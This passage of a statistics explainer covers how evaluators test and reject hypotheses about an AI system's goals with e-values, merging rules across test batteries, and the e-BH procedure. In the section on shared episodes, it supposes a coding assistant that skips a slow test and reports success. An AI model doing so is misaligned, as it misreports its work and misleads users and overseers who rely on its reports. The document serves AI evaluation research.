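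The third option is to learn the rival from earlier episodes. A simple rule predicts a miss with probability (misses so far + 1)/(episodes so far + 2). If the agent ignores three coins and then takes one, the rule gives those four results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. Dividing these by the goal's probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 gives factors of 5, 6.7, 7.5 and 0.22, with a product of about 56. The rival can also be something other than a goal, such as a neural network trained to forecast the system's next action, as long as its probabilities are fixed before each episode.

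The table compares the three options for the goal hypothesis with a 10% miss rate. The mixture puts half the stake on a rival that misses 70% of the coins and half on one that misses 30%.

| Rival | 3 misses in 4 levels | 7 misses in 10 | 5 misses in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rival, 70% misses | 114 | 30,500 | 0.001 |
| Mixture of 70% and 30% | 68 | 15,800 | 2.8 |
| Learned from earlier episodes | 56 | 10,400 | 1.5 |

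The mixture and the learned rival give e-values two or three times smaller than the single rival does when the single rival is right, but they keep the e-value from falling close to zero when it is wrong. For most goals, they seem the better choice.

The evaluator must not fit the rival to the episode it is meant to predict. In a single level, the rival that fits best in hindsight gives probability 1 to whatever the agent did. The factor is then 1/0.1 = 10 after a miss and 1/0.9 = 1.11 otherwise. Its expectation under the goal hypothesis is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2, twice the permitted maximum.

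### Converting p-values

Some evaluations produce only a p-value. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, show how to convert one. Any decreasing function of p works if it is never negative and the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most one. They call such a function a calibrator. A simple family is

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

The area under this curve is one for every κ. With κ = 1/2, the formula becomes 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. Smaller values of κ give larger e-values for very small p-values and smaller e-values for the rest. Madras and colleagues use this family in their search for behaviour patterns. They run a significance test on each batch of queries, convert its p-value to an e-value, and multiply the results into a running e-value.

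Converting a p-value into an e-value weakens the evidence. Three misses in four levels have a p-value of 0.0037 under the coin hypothesis, which converts to an e-value of about 8 with κ = 1/2, while the likelihood ratio for the same four levels was 114. With the same κ, an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625 or less, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary test. An e-value of 800 requires a p-value of about 0.0000004 or less, while the Bonferroni correction for 40 p-values requires only 0.00125.

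No calibrator can give more than 1/p. A calibrator is a decreasing function, so p times its value at p is at most the area under it up to p, which cannot exceed one. The evaluator must also choose κ before seeing the p-value. Choosing the best κ afterwards gives about 8.0 for p = 0.01. Some statistical software reports this figure, but Vovk and Wang warn that it is only an upper bound, not an e-value. Averaging over all κ gives a valid e-value of 4.5. An evaluator who has the original behaviour and a reasonable rival should therefore use the likelihood ratio, and convert a p-value only when nothing else is available.

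### Small errors in the behaviour model

The proof that the expectation is one assumes that p is exactly right, and small errors compound. If the expected factor under the true goal is 1.02 instead of 1, the expectation after 100 episodes can be as high as 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2. Markov's inequality then guarantees only that the e-value has at most a 36% chance of reaching 20, instead of 5%.

An excess of 2% is easy to overlook. In the coin case, it arises if an agent that pursues the coin misses 10.3% of the time instead of 10%. Estimating the miss rate to within 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 38,000 levels.

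How much harm this does depends on the rival. With the fixed 70% rival, an agent that misses 10.3% of the coins will almost never produce a large e-value. The e-value's high expectation comes from extremely rare runs, so the guarantee fails but the actual error rate stays low. A learned rival is more dangerous because it adapts to the agent's actual miss rate. Suppose agents that want the coin miss 15% of the time instead of the stated 10%. After 150 misses in 1,000 levels, the learned rival gives an e-value of about 5,800 against the 10% hypothesis, even though the agent wants the coin.

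*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) reviews results showing that an incorrect behaviour model almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. In some settings with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. These results concern estimating a goal rather than rejecting one, but both tasks rely on the same probabilities.

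One remedy that Schwarzer and colleagues describe is to estimate the behaviour model from agents whose rewards are known. An evaluator could train several agents that demonstrably pursue the coin and measure how often they miss it. This helps only if the system under test makes mistakes the same way the reference agents do.

The evaluator can also state the goal hypothesis more cautiously, as a miss rate of at most 15%, which is 1.5 times the original estimate. As with the paired choices, a ratio calculated at the boundary is valid for the whole range. The factor for an ignored coin falls from 7 to 4.7, and the expected log growth under the 70% rival falls from 1.03 to 0.77. The evaluator then needs only a few more episodes, about 4 instead of 3 to reach 20 and about 9 instead of 6 to 7 to reach 800.

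Ramdas and Wang give another correction for when the evaluator can bound the error directly. If no behaviour is more than 1.02 times as probable as the model implies, dividing each episode's factor by 1.02 makes the e-value valid again. In the coin case, this lowers the expected log growth only from 1.03 to 1.01.

Very confident behaviour models need a further safeguard. Suppose a softmax rule with a large β gives an ignored coin a probability of 1 in 10,000. One ignored coin then multiplies the e-value by 7,000 under the 70% rival, so one stumble over an obstacle is enough to reject the goal. If the true probability is 0.3 percentage points higher, the expected factor is about 22 instead of 1. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) addresses the problem of one extreme factor ruining the whole product. Building on a proposal by the statistician Peter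 Huber, it widens the null hypothesis to include every distribution close to the model and keeps each ratio between a floor and a ceiling. With a ceiling of 7, an error of 0.3 percentage points can add only about 0.02 to the expected factor.

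## Merging e-values from several test batteries

An evaluator often tests the same goal with several test batteries, each a fixed set of tasks or prompts. Suppose three batteries yield e-values of 20, 12 and 0.5 for the hypothesis that a coding assistant pursues goal k. The first two count against the goal, while the third slightly favours it over the rival prediction. To make one decision, the evaluator needs to merge these into one e-value. Multiplying gives 20 × 12 × 0.5 = 120, and averaging gives 32.5/3, or about 10.8. With a threshold of 20, the evaluator would reject the goal using the product but not the average.

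Which merging rule is valid depends on how the batteries are related, and the evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the e-values. Reporting the largest e-value is not valid because its expectation can be well above one. Choosing which goal to test after seeing the recordings causes the same problem, since it also selects the most extreme result.

### When to multiply

E-values from different batteries can be multiplied for the same reason as e-values from different episodes, provided that each battery's e-value for a true goal has an expectation of at most one given the earlier ones. Adding a battery then cannot raise a true goal's product on average. Statisticians call such e-values sequential. The condition needs to hold for only one ordering of the batteries.

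Independent e-values are a special case of sequential e-values, which can also depend on earlier results. For example, the evaluator can use the first battery to choose a better rival for the second. In *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, Vovk and Wang (2022) simulated this benefit by testing the hypothesis that the mean was zero on normally distributed data with a true mean of 0.3. With enough data, rivals updated after each observation gave more evidence than a rival fixed at the wrong value of 0.1.

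### When to average

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however the terms are related. If the evaluator gives three batteries with e-values E₁, E₂ and E₃ the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to one, then

expectation of (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃) ≤ w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

The weighted average is therefore an e-value under arbitrary dependence. An evaluator who expects the first battery to be the most informative might give it half the weight and the other two a quarter each, so that e-values of 20, 12 and 0.5 average to 13.1. The weights must not depend on the results, since putting all the weight on the best result would mean reporting the largest e-value.

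In gambling terms, multiplying e-values means staking all the winnings from one battery on the next, while averaging them means dividing the first dollar among the batteries and adding up the payoffs.

Koning (2026) points out in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* that averaging also works for a little-used kind of classical test, whose result can be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 ("do not reject") or 1 ("reject"). If one of three ordinary 5% tests rejects, the average result is 1/3. Dividing by 5% gives an e-value of 6.7, which Koning would read as a rejection at the 15% level.

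### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two graders score the same episodes and always agree. If the goal is true, each grader's e-value is 20 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise, so each has an expectation of one. The product is 400 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise, so its expectation is 400/20 = 20, which is too large for a valid e-value. The average is still 20 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise, so it is valid because its expectation is one.

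At a threshold of 20, the mistake does no harm in this example, because the product reaches 20 only when a single grader's e-value does. It does harm at higher thresholds. With 20 overlapping goals, the Bonferroni threshold is 400. A true goal's e-value should reach 400 with probability at most 0.25%, but the product reaches it 5% of the time.

The same thing happens with likelihood ratios. In the CoinRun example, an agent that ignored three coins out of four gave the coin goal an e-value of 114. Counting those four levels twice would give about 13,000, far above the threshold of 800 for 40 overlapping goals. An agent that does pursue the coin ignores three or more of the four coins with probability 0.37%, about three times the error probability that this threshold allows.

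### Which rules cannot be improved

Vovk and Wang prove that the unweighted average is essentially the best merging rule among those that treat all batteries alike and stay valid however the batteries' e-values depend on one another. Whenever another such rule gives a merged e-value above one, the average is at least as large.

Suppose a rule merged 20, 12 and 0.5 into 13 instead of their average, 10.8. Suppose also that, for a true goal, the batteries produce these three numbers in random order with probability 1/10.8, and all produce zero otherwise. Each battery's e-value then has an expectation of 10.8/10.8 = 1, so all three are valid. But the merged value would be 13 with probability 1/10.8, so its expectation would be at least 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1 and makes the rule invalid.

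Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, removes the requirement to treat all batteries alike. A merging rule is admissible if no other valid rule always gives an e-value at least as large and sometimes gives a larger one. Wang proves that the admissible rules are exactly the weighted averages of the e-values and the constant 1. The weight on the constant corresponds to the share of her money that the gambler does not bet.

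Wang's original proof uses advanced results from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching distributions as efficiently as possible. *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) gives a shorter argument, which treats the merged value as a height above each possible combination of e-values. If combinations are assigned probabilities that make every battery's e-value average one, a true hypothesis could produce them with those probabilities, so their average height must be at most one. It follows that some flat surface lies on or above all the heights and has height one where every e-value is one. Heights are never negative, so the surface cannot slope downwards as any e-value grows, and its formula is a weighted average. Clerico's proof, unlike Wang's, also covers rules in which a larger e-value can lower the merged value.

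Under arbitrary dependence, evidence from different batteries cannot accumulate. If three batteries each give an e-value of 15, no valid rule can return a merged e-value above 15, because all three may have measured the same thing. If the batteries are independent, multiplying their e-values gives a valid merged e-value of 3,375.

Wang's theorem covers rules that use only the e-values and make no assumption about how they are related. An evaluator who knows more can sometimes do better:

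- If two e-values are not positively correlated, their expected product is at most one, so the evaluator can multiply them.
- If the expected product is at most some known number, dividing the product by that number makes it valid. For the two identical graders this number is 20, and 400/20 gives back the e-value of a single grader.
- If the batteries are equally sized random samples from one pool of prompts, scored in the same way, their order carries no information. The evaluator can then reject as soon as any running average reaches 20. For 20, 12 and 0.5, the running averages are 20, 16 and 10.8, so this rule rejects the goal although the final average does not.

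For independent e-values, Vovk and Wang prove a weaker result in favour of the product, that no valid rule gives more than it when every e-value is at least one. For instance, under a true hypothesis, one e-value might be 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise zero, and another might be 12 with probability 1/12 and otherwise zero. Both values occur together with probability 1/240, so a rule that returned more than 240 for them would have an expectation above one. The result does not cover the example with 0.5, which is below one, and with many batteries some e-values will usually be below one too.

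### Between the product and the average

If any e-value is zero, the product is zero. Ramdas and Wang give an example in which the hypothesis is false and each e-value is 4 or 0 with equal probability. The expected product doubles with every e-value, but the product soon reaches zero and stays there. A gambler who stakes only a third of her money on each e-value multiplies her money by 2 or by 2/3 each time, so it typically grows by about 15% per e-value.

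U-statistics are another compromise. The evaluator chooses a number n, multiplies together the e-values in every set of n, and averages the products. The result is the plain average when n = 1 and the product of all the e-values when n equals the number of batteries. For e-values of 20, 12 and 0.5 with n = 2, the products are 240, 10 and 6, and their average is about 85. U-statistics are valid for sequential e-values because each product is a valid e-value, and so is the average of the products.

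Martingale merging includes all these rules. A martingale is the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. Before each battery, the gambler chooses a fraction λ of her current wealth to stake, using only the earlier e-values. After an e-value e, her wealth is multiplied by

1 − λ + λe.

Staking all the money held so far on each e-value in turn gives their product, and staking an equal share of the first dollar on each gives their average. In their 2022 paper, Vovk and Wang prove that for any merging rule valid for all sequential e-values, some martingale rule always gives a merged value at least as large.

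| Rule | Valid for | 20, 12, 0.5 | 20, 12, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Any e-values | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Stake half the wealth each time | Sequential e-values | 51 | 34 |
| U-statistic with n = 2 | Sequential e-values | 85 | 80 |
| Product | Sequential e-values | 120 | 0 |

Under some martingale rules, a smaller e-value from one battery can give a larger merged result. For example, a gambler who starts with 1, stakes everything on each battery in turn and stops once she has at least 20 will end with 20 if the batteries give 20, 12 and 0.5. If the first e-value had been 19, she would have continued to the second battery and stopped with 19 × 12 = 228.

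Ramdas and Wang suggest a default for evaluators who don't know what e-values to expect. It stakes nothing on the first e-value, then stakes on each later one whichever fraction would have grown fastest on those before it, up to a chosen limit. In the long run, the merged e-value grows as fast as it would with the best fixed fraction, if the e-values behave like independent draws from one distribution. The method does badly with only three batteries because it ignores the first one. For example, with a limit of one half, it merges e-values of 20, 12 and 0.5 into 4.9.

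### Grouping the batteries

Many evaluations include some batteries that reuse material and others that do not. The evaluator can then average within groups and multiply across them:

1. Before seeing any e-values, put batteries that share episodes, prompts or graders in the same group.
2. Average the e-values in each group.
3. Multiply the averages of different groups only if there is a good argument that each e-value in the later group has an expectation of at most one given the results of the earlier groups.
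4. Where there is no such argument, merge the groups and average.

The two basic rules make this valid. If every e-value in a group meets the condition in step 3, so does the group's average, and the product rule then applies to the averages. Vovk and Wang describe the same product of averages for sequential e-values. The statistics are established, but deciding which batteries belong together requires judgement about the evaluation.

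Suppose two graders score the same coding tasks and produce e-values of 18 and 10 against a candidate goal. Two other batteries share a set of prompts and give 6 and 2, and a fifth with new tasks and a new grader gives 1.5. Averaging within each group gives 14, 4 and 1.5, and multiplying those averages gives 84. Multiplying all five e-values would give 3,240, and averaging all five would give 7.5. For 40 overlapping goals with a threshold of 800, only the product of all five would reject the goal, and that product is unjustified because some of the batteries share tasks or prompts.

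Shared prompts can cause trouble even when the system answers them afresh. Take the earlier hypothesis that the system favours k in at least 70% of choices, where each choice for k multiplies the e-value by 4/7 and each choice against it by 2. Suppose the system always favours k on 70% of prompts and never on the rest. For one randomly chosen prompt the expected factor is 1. If a second battery reuses the prompt, the system makes the same choice again, and the expected product is

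0.7 × (4/7)² + 0.3 × 2² ≈ 1.43.

For 20 reused prompts, the expected product is about 1,250. Reusing prompts is harmless if the hypothesis gives the right probability for each prompt separately and the system retains no memory between batteries.

A shared grader can have a similar effect. If the evaluator happens to pick a strict grader, the e-values from all the batteries that grader scores may be too high. Averaging solves this only if strict and lenient graders balance out, so that each e-value is valid by itself. If every available grader is too strict, neither the individual e-values nor their average is valid.

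The condition in step 3 is harder to defend when separate teams hold separate information about the system.

### Why dependent p-values are harder to merge

The average of two p-values is not generally a p-value. Suppose each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and whenever the first is below 0.1, the two add up to exactly 0.1. Their average is then 0.05 with probability 10%, but a p-value should be 0.05 or less with probability at most 5%.

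Some rules for merging p-values work under arbitrary dependence, but none is best overall. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by K, the number of p-values. Hommel's rule multiplies the k-th smallest by K/k for each k, takes the lowest result, and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For p-values of 0.01, 0.012 and 0.04, Bonferroni gives 0.03 and Hommel gives 0.033. For three p-values of 0.01, Bonferroni gives 0.03 but Hommel gives 0.018.

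Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, construct a rule that is never worse than Hommel's and sometimes better. They prove that no valid rule improves on theirs when K is not prime, but this is not generally true when K is prime. For e-values, the corresponding rule is the weighted average.

Independent p-values are much easier to merge. Fisher's method, which is based on their product, merges p-values of 0.01, 0.012 and 0.04 into one of about 0.0004. In a simulation by Vovk and Wang with 10,000 independent observations, Fisher's method gave a stronger result than multiplying e-values for about the first 2,000 observations, after which the product of e-values caught up.

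Vovk and colleagues warn that a test that assumes independence may reject a true hypothesis because the independence assumption is wrong. Likewise, a large product of e-values is evidence against the goal only if multiplying them was valid.

### What a merged rejection means

A goal hypothesis makes separate predictions for each battery, such as how often the system will favour k in conversations and how often in long coding tasks. A merged e-value tests the claim that all these predictions are correct. Rejecting that claim means that the predictions are wrong in at least one battery, but not necessarily in all of them.

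In the example of 20, 12 and 0.5, the product of 120 is enough to reject an exclusive goal k, even though the third e-value is slight evidence for it. If the first two batteries are conversations and the third is long coding tasks, the assistant may pursue k only when coding. The evaluator has rejected "the assistant pursues k in all three batteries", but "the assistant pursues k in at least one" could still be true. If k is harmful, the evaluator needs to rule out the second claim. A wrong behaviour model for a single battery can also cause a merged rejection, even if the assistant pursues the goal in every battery.

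To show that the goal fails in every battery, the evaluator can use the smallest e-value. If the goal's predictions are correct in at least one battery, that battery's e-value has an expectation of at most one, and the smallest e-value cannot exceed it. The smallest is therefore a valid e-value for the claim that the goal holds in at least one battery, however the batteries are related. Rejecting that claim at a threshold of 20 requires every battery's e-value to reach 20. Here the smallest e-value is 0.5, so the evaluator has no evidence that the assistant lacks the goal in all three settings.

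## Deciding which goals to reject with the e-BH procedure

Once each goal hypothesis has a single e-value, the evaluator must decide which goals to reject. When the goals overlap and the aim is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the standard method is the e-BH procedure. Wang and Ramdas designed it as the e-value version of a 1995 rule for p-values. Unlike that rule, e-BH needs no assumptions about how the values depend on one another.

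### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule for p-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/K, then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. With 40 goals and α = 5%, the limit is 0.125% for the smallest p-value, 1.25% for the tenth and 5% for the last. If ten p-values lie between 1% and 1.25% and the rest are large, BH rejects those ten hypotheses. The Bonferroni correction, which uses a limit of 0.125% for every p-value, rejects none. BH can be more lenient because one false rejection is a smaller share of ten rejections than of one.

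*On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) summarises the known guarantees for BH. Let K₀ be the number of true hypotheses. If the p-values are independent, the FDR of BH is at most αK₀/K. The same limit holds under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), which roughly means that when the p-value of a true hypothesis is larger, the other p-values tend to be larger too.

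With no assumption about dependence, the limit is higher by a factor of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

For 40 hypotheses this factor is about 4.28, so an evaluator who aims for an FDR of 5% could end up with one as high as 21%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) correction restores the guarantee by running BH at α divided by this factor, which is about 1.17% here. The limit for the tenth-smallest p-value then falls from 1.25% to 0.29%.

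The full factor of 4.28 arises only in contrived cases. For about twenty years, most statisticians believed that BH needed no correction for two-sided tests on correlated normal measurements, a very common kind of data. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, in which a shared random factor affects all the measurements. Certain values of this factor lead BH to reject more of the false hypotheses, which loosens the limit for every p-value, and also make the results for the true hypotheses more extreme. At α = 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

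That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) reports larger ones. At α = 5%, the worst-case FDR for correlated normal measurements is at least 6.3% with two-sided tests and 8.1% with one-sided ones. As α shrinks, the ratio of the worst-case FDR to α grows without limit.

### Evidence from shared episodes

An evaluator who scores the same episodes against many goals can seldom show that the results meet the PRDS condition. The hypothetical coding assistant, for example, may aim to pass the tests, please the user and finish quickly. If it skips a slow test and reports success, that is evidence against the goal of passing the tests and for the goal of finishing quickly. Whether it is evidence for or against the goal of pleasing the user depends on what the user wanted. In another episode, one action may serve all three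 goals. The e-values for two goals can therefore move together in some tasks and in opposite directions in others.

To work out the overall dependence, the evaluator would need the joint probabilities of all the behaviour used in the hypothesis tests, which an overlapping goal hypothesis does not specify. For example, the hypothesis that the assistant favours passing the tests in at least 70% of choices does not specify how likely it is to please the user as well in those choices. That probability depends on the assistant's other objectives, which the evaluator is still trying to find out. Ramdas and Wang note that PRDS is often hard to verify in genetics and finance too, partly because it also restricts how the true hypotheses relate to the false ones.

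Negative dependence between true and false hypotheses is a particular concern because many tasks make the system choose between two goals. In Lei's one-sided examples, the measurements for true hypotheses are positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with those for false hypotheses. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a bound on the FDR of BH that does not grow with the number of hypotheses if the p-values of the true hypotheses are weakly negatively dependent on one another. But the evaluator would have to justify that condition too.

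### The e-BH procedure step by step

The e-BH procedure takes K e-values and a limit α on the FDR:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the k-th largest with the threshold K/(kα), for every k from 1 to K.
3. Find the largest k at which the e-value is at or above its threshold.
4. Reject the k goals with the largest e-values. If no e-value reaches its threshold, reject nothing.

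As an invented example, consider ten overlapping goals with α = 0.1. Since K/α = 100, the thresholds are 100/k.

| k | k-th largest e-value | Threshold 100/k | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 120 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 60 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | Yes |
| 5 | 19 | 20 | No |
| 6 | 15 | 16.7 | No |
| 7 | 8 | 14.3 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 12.5 | No |
| 9 | 0.9 | 11.1 | No |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 | No |

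The largest k that works is 4, so the evaluator rejects four goals. The Bonferroni correction requires an e-value of 100 and rejects two. The e-Holm procedure, which also controls the family-wise error rate, has a threshold of 37.9 here and rejects three. An uncorrected threshold of 1/α = 10 would reject six, but it does not guarantee an FDR of at most 10% when goals overlap.

Markov's inequality motivates the thresholds. A true goal's e-value reaches a fixed number t with probability at most 1/t, so ten true goals would produce at most 10/t false rejections on average. At t = 25 this bound is 0.4, which is 10% of the four rejections. Lowering t to 19 would give five rejections and raise the bound to 0.53, or 10.5% of them, which is above the 10% limit. This argument does not prove that the rule works, because Markov's inequality applies to a fixed t and e-BH chooses t after seeing the e-values.

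The evaluator has to check every row, even after one fails. If the sixth e-value were 17 instead of 15, it would exceed its threshold of 16.7 and the evaluator would reject six goals. These would include the fifth goal, although its e-value of 19 is below the threshold in its own row. Whether e-BH rejects a goal can therefore depend on the evidence about other goals. This makes sense because the procedure limits the share of errors in the whole list of rejected goals.

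### Why the bound holds under any dependence

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a proof in only a few lines. Let R be the number of rejected goals and Eⱼ the e-value of goal j. Let Dⱼ be 1 if the procedure rejects goal j and 0 otherwise.

1. The share of false rejections is the sum of Dⱼ/R over the true goals, or zero if R = 0.

2. By the definition of e-BH, every rejected goal has Eⱼ ≥ K/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αEⱼ/K. For a goal that is not rejected, Dⱼ is zero and αEⱼ/K cannot be negative. In both cases,

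 Dⱼ/R ≤ αEⱼ/K.

3. Adding this up over the true goals gives

 share of false rejections ≤ (α/K) × (sum of Eⱼ over the true goals).

4. Taking expectations, and using the fact that each true goal's e-value has an expectation of at most one,

 FDR ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the expectations of Eⱼ over the true goals) ≤ αK₀/K.

Step 2 makes dependence irrelevant. The number of rejections R depends on all the e-values, so any link between the goals could affect the FDR through R. Step 2 replaces R with the goal's own e-value, using an inequality that holds in every possible outcome rather than just on average. This leaves a sum whose expectation does not depend on how its terms are related. Averaging e-values from dependent batteries is valid for the same reason.

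The same argument fails for p-values. For a true hypothesis and a fixed limit c, the quantity that equals 1/c when the p-value is at most c, and zero otherwise, has an expectation of at most one. But BH uses the limit c = αR/K, which depends on the data. In the worst case, c is always the smallest of the limits α/K, 2α/K, …, α that is at least as large as the p-value. A p-value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 falls between (k − 1)α/K and kα/K with probability α/K, and the quantity is then K/(kα). Each k from 1 to K therefore adds 1/k to the expectation, and the total is the BY factor, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

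The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, and e-BH is BH applied to these reciprocals. An evaluator who treated them as ordinary p-values, and so added the unnecessary BY correction, would multiply every e-value threshold in the example by 2.93, the factor for ten hypotheses. The evaluator would then reject only the goal with an e-value of 400, three fewer goals than without the correction.

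### What else follows from the proof

The proof relies only on every rejected goal having an e-value of at least K/(αR). Wang and Ramdas point out that any other set of rejections that meets this condition has the same FDR limit, even if the evaluator picks the set after seeing the results. Suppose only the goals with e-values of 60 and 26 are harmful, and the evaluator decides afterwards to report on those two alone. Rejecting both would require each e-value to be at least 50, and rejecting just one would require its e-value to be at least 100, so neither rejection can be reported under the 10% limit. If the evaluator had put the two harmful goals in a separate list before seeing any data, the thresholds would have been 10 for two rejections and 20 for one, and e-BH would have rejected both.

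The evaluator can also choose α after seeing the e-values, but this changes the guarantee. Dividing both sides of step 3 by α removes α from the bound on the right. Ramdas and Wang show that the expected ratio of the share of false rejections to α is therefore at most K₀/K, however the evaluator chose α. In the example, raising α from 10% to 12% increases the rejections from four to six. The evaluator may report this result, but the guarantee now applies to that ratio and no longer limits the FDR to a fixed percentage.

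The bound αK₀/K is the best possible without more information about the e-values. Suppose all ten goals are true, and the ten e-values are all 10 with probability 0.1 and all zero otherwise. Each e-value has an expectation of one, so all are valid. At α = 0.1, e-BH rejects all ten goals whenever the e-values are 10, so the FDR is exactly 10%, which equals the bound.

Wang and Ramdas also prove that e-BH is optimal among rules that apply the same increasing function to every e-value and then compare the results with fixed thresholds. Any such rule that keeps the FDR at or below α for all possible e-values rejects only goals that e-BH also rejects. Other kinds of methods can reject more.

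### When the e-values are not quite valid

A wrong behaviour model can give a true goal's e-value an expectation above one. The effect on the FDR follows from step 4, the only step that uses the expectations. If the e-values of the true goals have expectations that average 1.3, then

FDR ≤ (α/K) × 1.3K₀ = 1.3αK₀/K ≤ 1.3α.

If the e-values of the true goals have an average expectation of 1.3, the FDR at α = 10% is at most 13%. Only the average matters, so the same bound applies if nine of ten true goals have valid e-values with an expectation of 1 and the tenth has an e-value with an expectation of 4. The bound is tighter if some goals are false. With seven true goals out of ten and the same average, it is 9.1%, which is below the original 10%, but an evaluator cannot rely on this because they do not know the number of true goals, K₀. Wang and Ramdas say they know of no comparably simple result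 for BH.

The result is reassuring only if the final e-values are nearly valid. As with the CoinRun agent, an excess of 2% per episode can compound to an expectation of 7.2 after 100 episodes. If every true goal's e-value had that expectation, the bound at α = 10% would be 72%. One mistake could easily affect many goals, for example if the evaluator used the same softmax rule for all of them and overestimated how reliably the system picks the best action. Improving the behaviour model would reduce the error rate more than any change to the rejection rule.

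### Exclusive goals

The threshold K/(kα) is lowest when k = K, where it equals 1/α, so the e-BH procedure never rejects a goal whose e-value is below 1/α. If only one goal can be true, the procedure rejects it with probability at most α, which is the same bound that a plain threshold of 1/α gives.

e-BH is safe for exclusive goals, but the plain threshold is a better choice because it rejects at least as many false goals. If the ten goals in the example were exclusive, the plain threshold of 10 would reject six and e-BH would reject four.

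The FDR bound also understates the risk of rejecting the true goal. With one true goal out of ten and α = 0.1, the bound αK₀/K is 1%, but e-BH may reject the true goal in as many as 10% of evaluations.

### How many hypotheses e-BH rejects in simulations

Wang and Ramdas compared the procedures in two kinds of simulation. Both show how much the guarantee reduces the number of rejections, though neither involves AI systems or goals.

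In the first kind, each hypothesis has one normally distributed measurement, with a mean of 0 if the hypothesis is true and −3 if it is false. The p-values are exact, and the e-values are likelihood ratios with the correct rival. The averages are over 1,000 runs.

The second kind of simulation resembles an adaptive evaluation. It has 500 investments, and the null hypothesis for each is that it makes no profit on average. About a quarter of these hypotheses are false. The simulated researcher tries the investments in a fixed order, up to 50 times each, and moves on early if the procedure can already reject one more hypothesis. Each e-value is the product of the returns so far, and each p-value is the reciprocal of the highest product reached. These averages come from 500 runs.

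The table gives the average number of rejections at α = 5%.

| Simulation | BH | BY | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent measurements, 200 hypotheses false | 148.7 | 78.8 | 70.6 |
| The same with correlations of 0.5 | 144.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 |
| 20,000 independent measurements, 10,000 false | 8,564 | 4,818 | 5,234 |
| 20,000 independent measurements, 1,000 false | 520 | 178 | 109 |
| 500 investments, up to 50 trials each | 77.0 | 70.6 | 74.4 |
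| 500 investments, up to 10 trials each | 49.3 | 38.4 | 47.7 |

With exact p-values, BH rejects about twice as many hypotheses as e-BH when 200 out of 1,000 are false, and almost five times as many when only 1,000 out of 20,000 are false. BY, which like e-BH is valid under any dependence, also does better than e-BH unless many hypotheses are false. When half of them are false, e-BH does better than BY. e-BH may therefore suit evaluations of goals, because an evaluator who lists dozens of candidates probably expects most of them to be false.

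In the investment simulations, e-BH rejects almost as many hypotheses as BH and more than BY, with the biggest advantage over BY when there are few trials. This design favours e-BH because the p-values were made from e-values. It also most closely resembles the tests described here, in which the evaluator multiplies likelihood ratios over episodes. BH has no guarantee in these runs because the decision to move on depends on earlier results, which makes the p-values dependent. The e-BH guarantee still holds if the e-values come from e-processes, which remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

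The actual error rates were far below the limit. In the run with 1,000 independent measurements, 0.43% of e-BH's rejections were false on average, compared with 4.07% for BH. In the investment run with 50 trials, the averages were 1.58% for e-BH and 2.13% for BH. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) identifies this conservativeness as the main obstacle to wider use of e-BH, since a procedure with an error rate far below its limit usually also fails to reject some false hypotheses that it could have rejected.

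Wang and Ramdas also compared e-BH with BY on real data, the monthly prices of 496 cryptocurrencies from 2015 to 2021. Each e-value was the final wealth of an investor who started with $1 in one currency. When the investor kept half the wealth in the currency and rebalanced every month, e-BH at 5% found 42 currencies with positive expected returns and BY found 15. With a buy-and-hold strategy, e-BH found 3 and BY found 11. Nobody knows which findings are correct, but the comparison shows that the choice of bet can matter more than the choice of procedure. When testing goals, the equivalent of choosing a bet is choosing the rival prediction.

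### When ordinary BH is the better choice

BH is better when the evaluator has accurate p-values and good reason to think they are independent or positively dependent. An evaluator could arrange this by testing each goal on its own episodes, with the number of episodes fixed in advance and the system's memory cleared each time. BH would then have the same FDR limit as e-BH, αK₀/K, and would usually reject more goals.

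Testing 40 goals on 20 separate episodes each takes 800 episodes, but only 20 of them provide evidence about any given goal. With e-BH, all 800 can count towards every goal, although an episode adds little evidence about a goal if that goal and its rival predict the same behaviour. Separate episodes therefore make most sense when each goal needs its own tasks, because an episode designed for one goal would then provide little evidence about the others.

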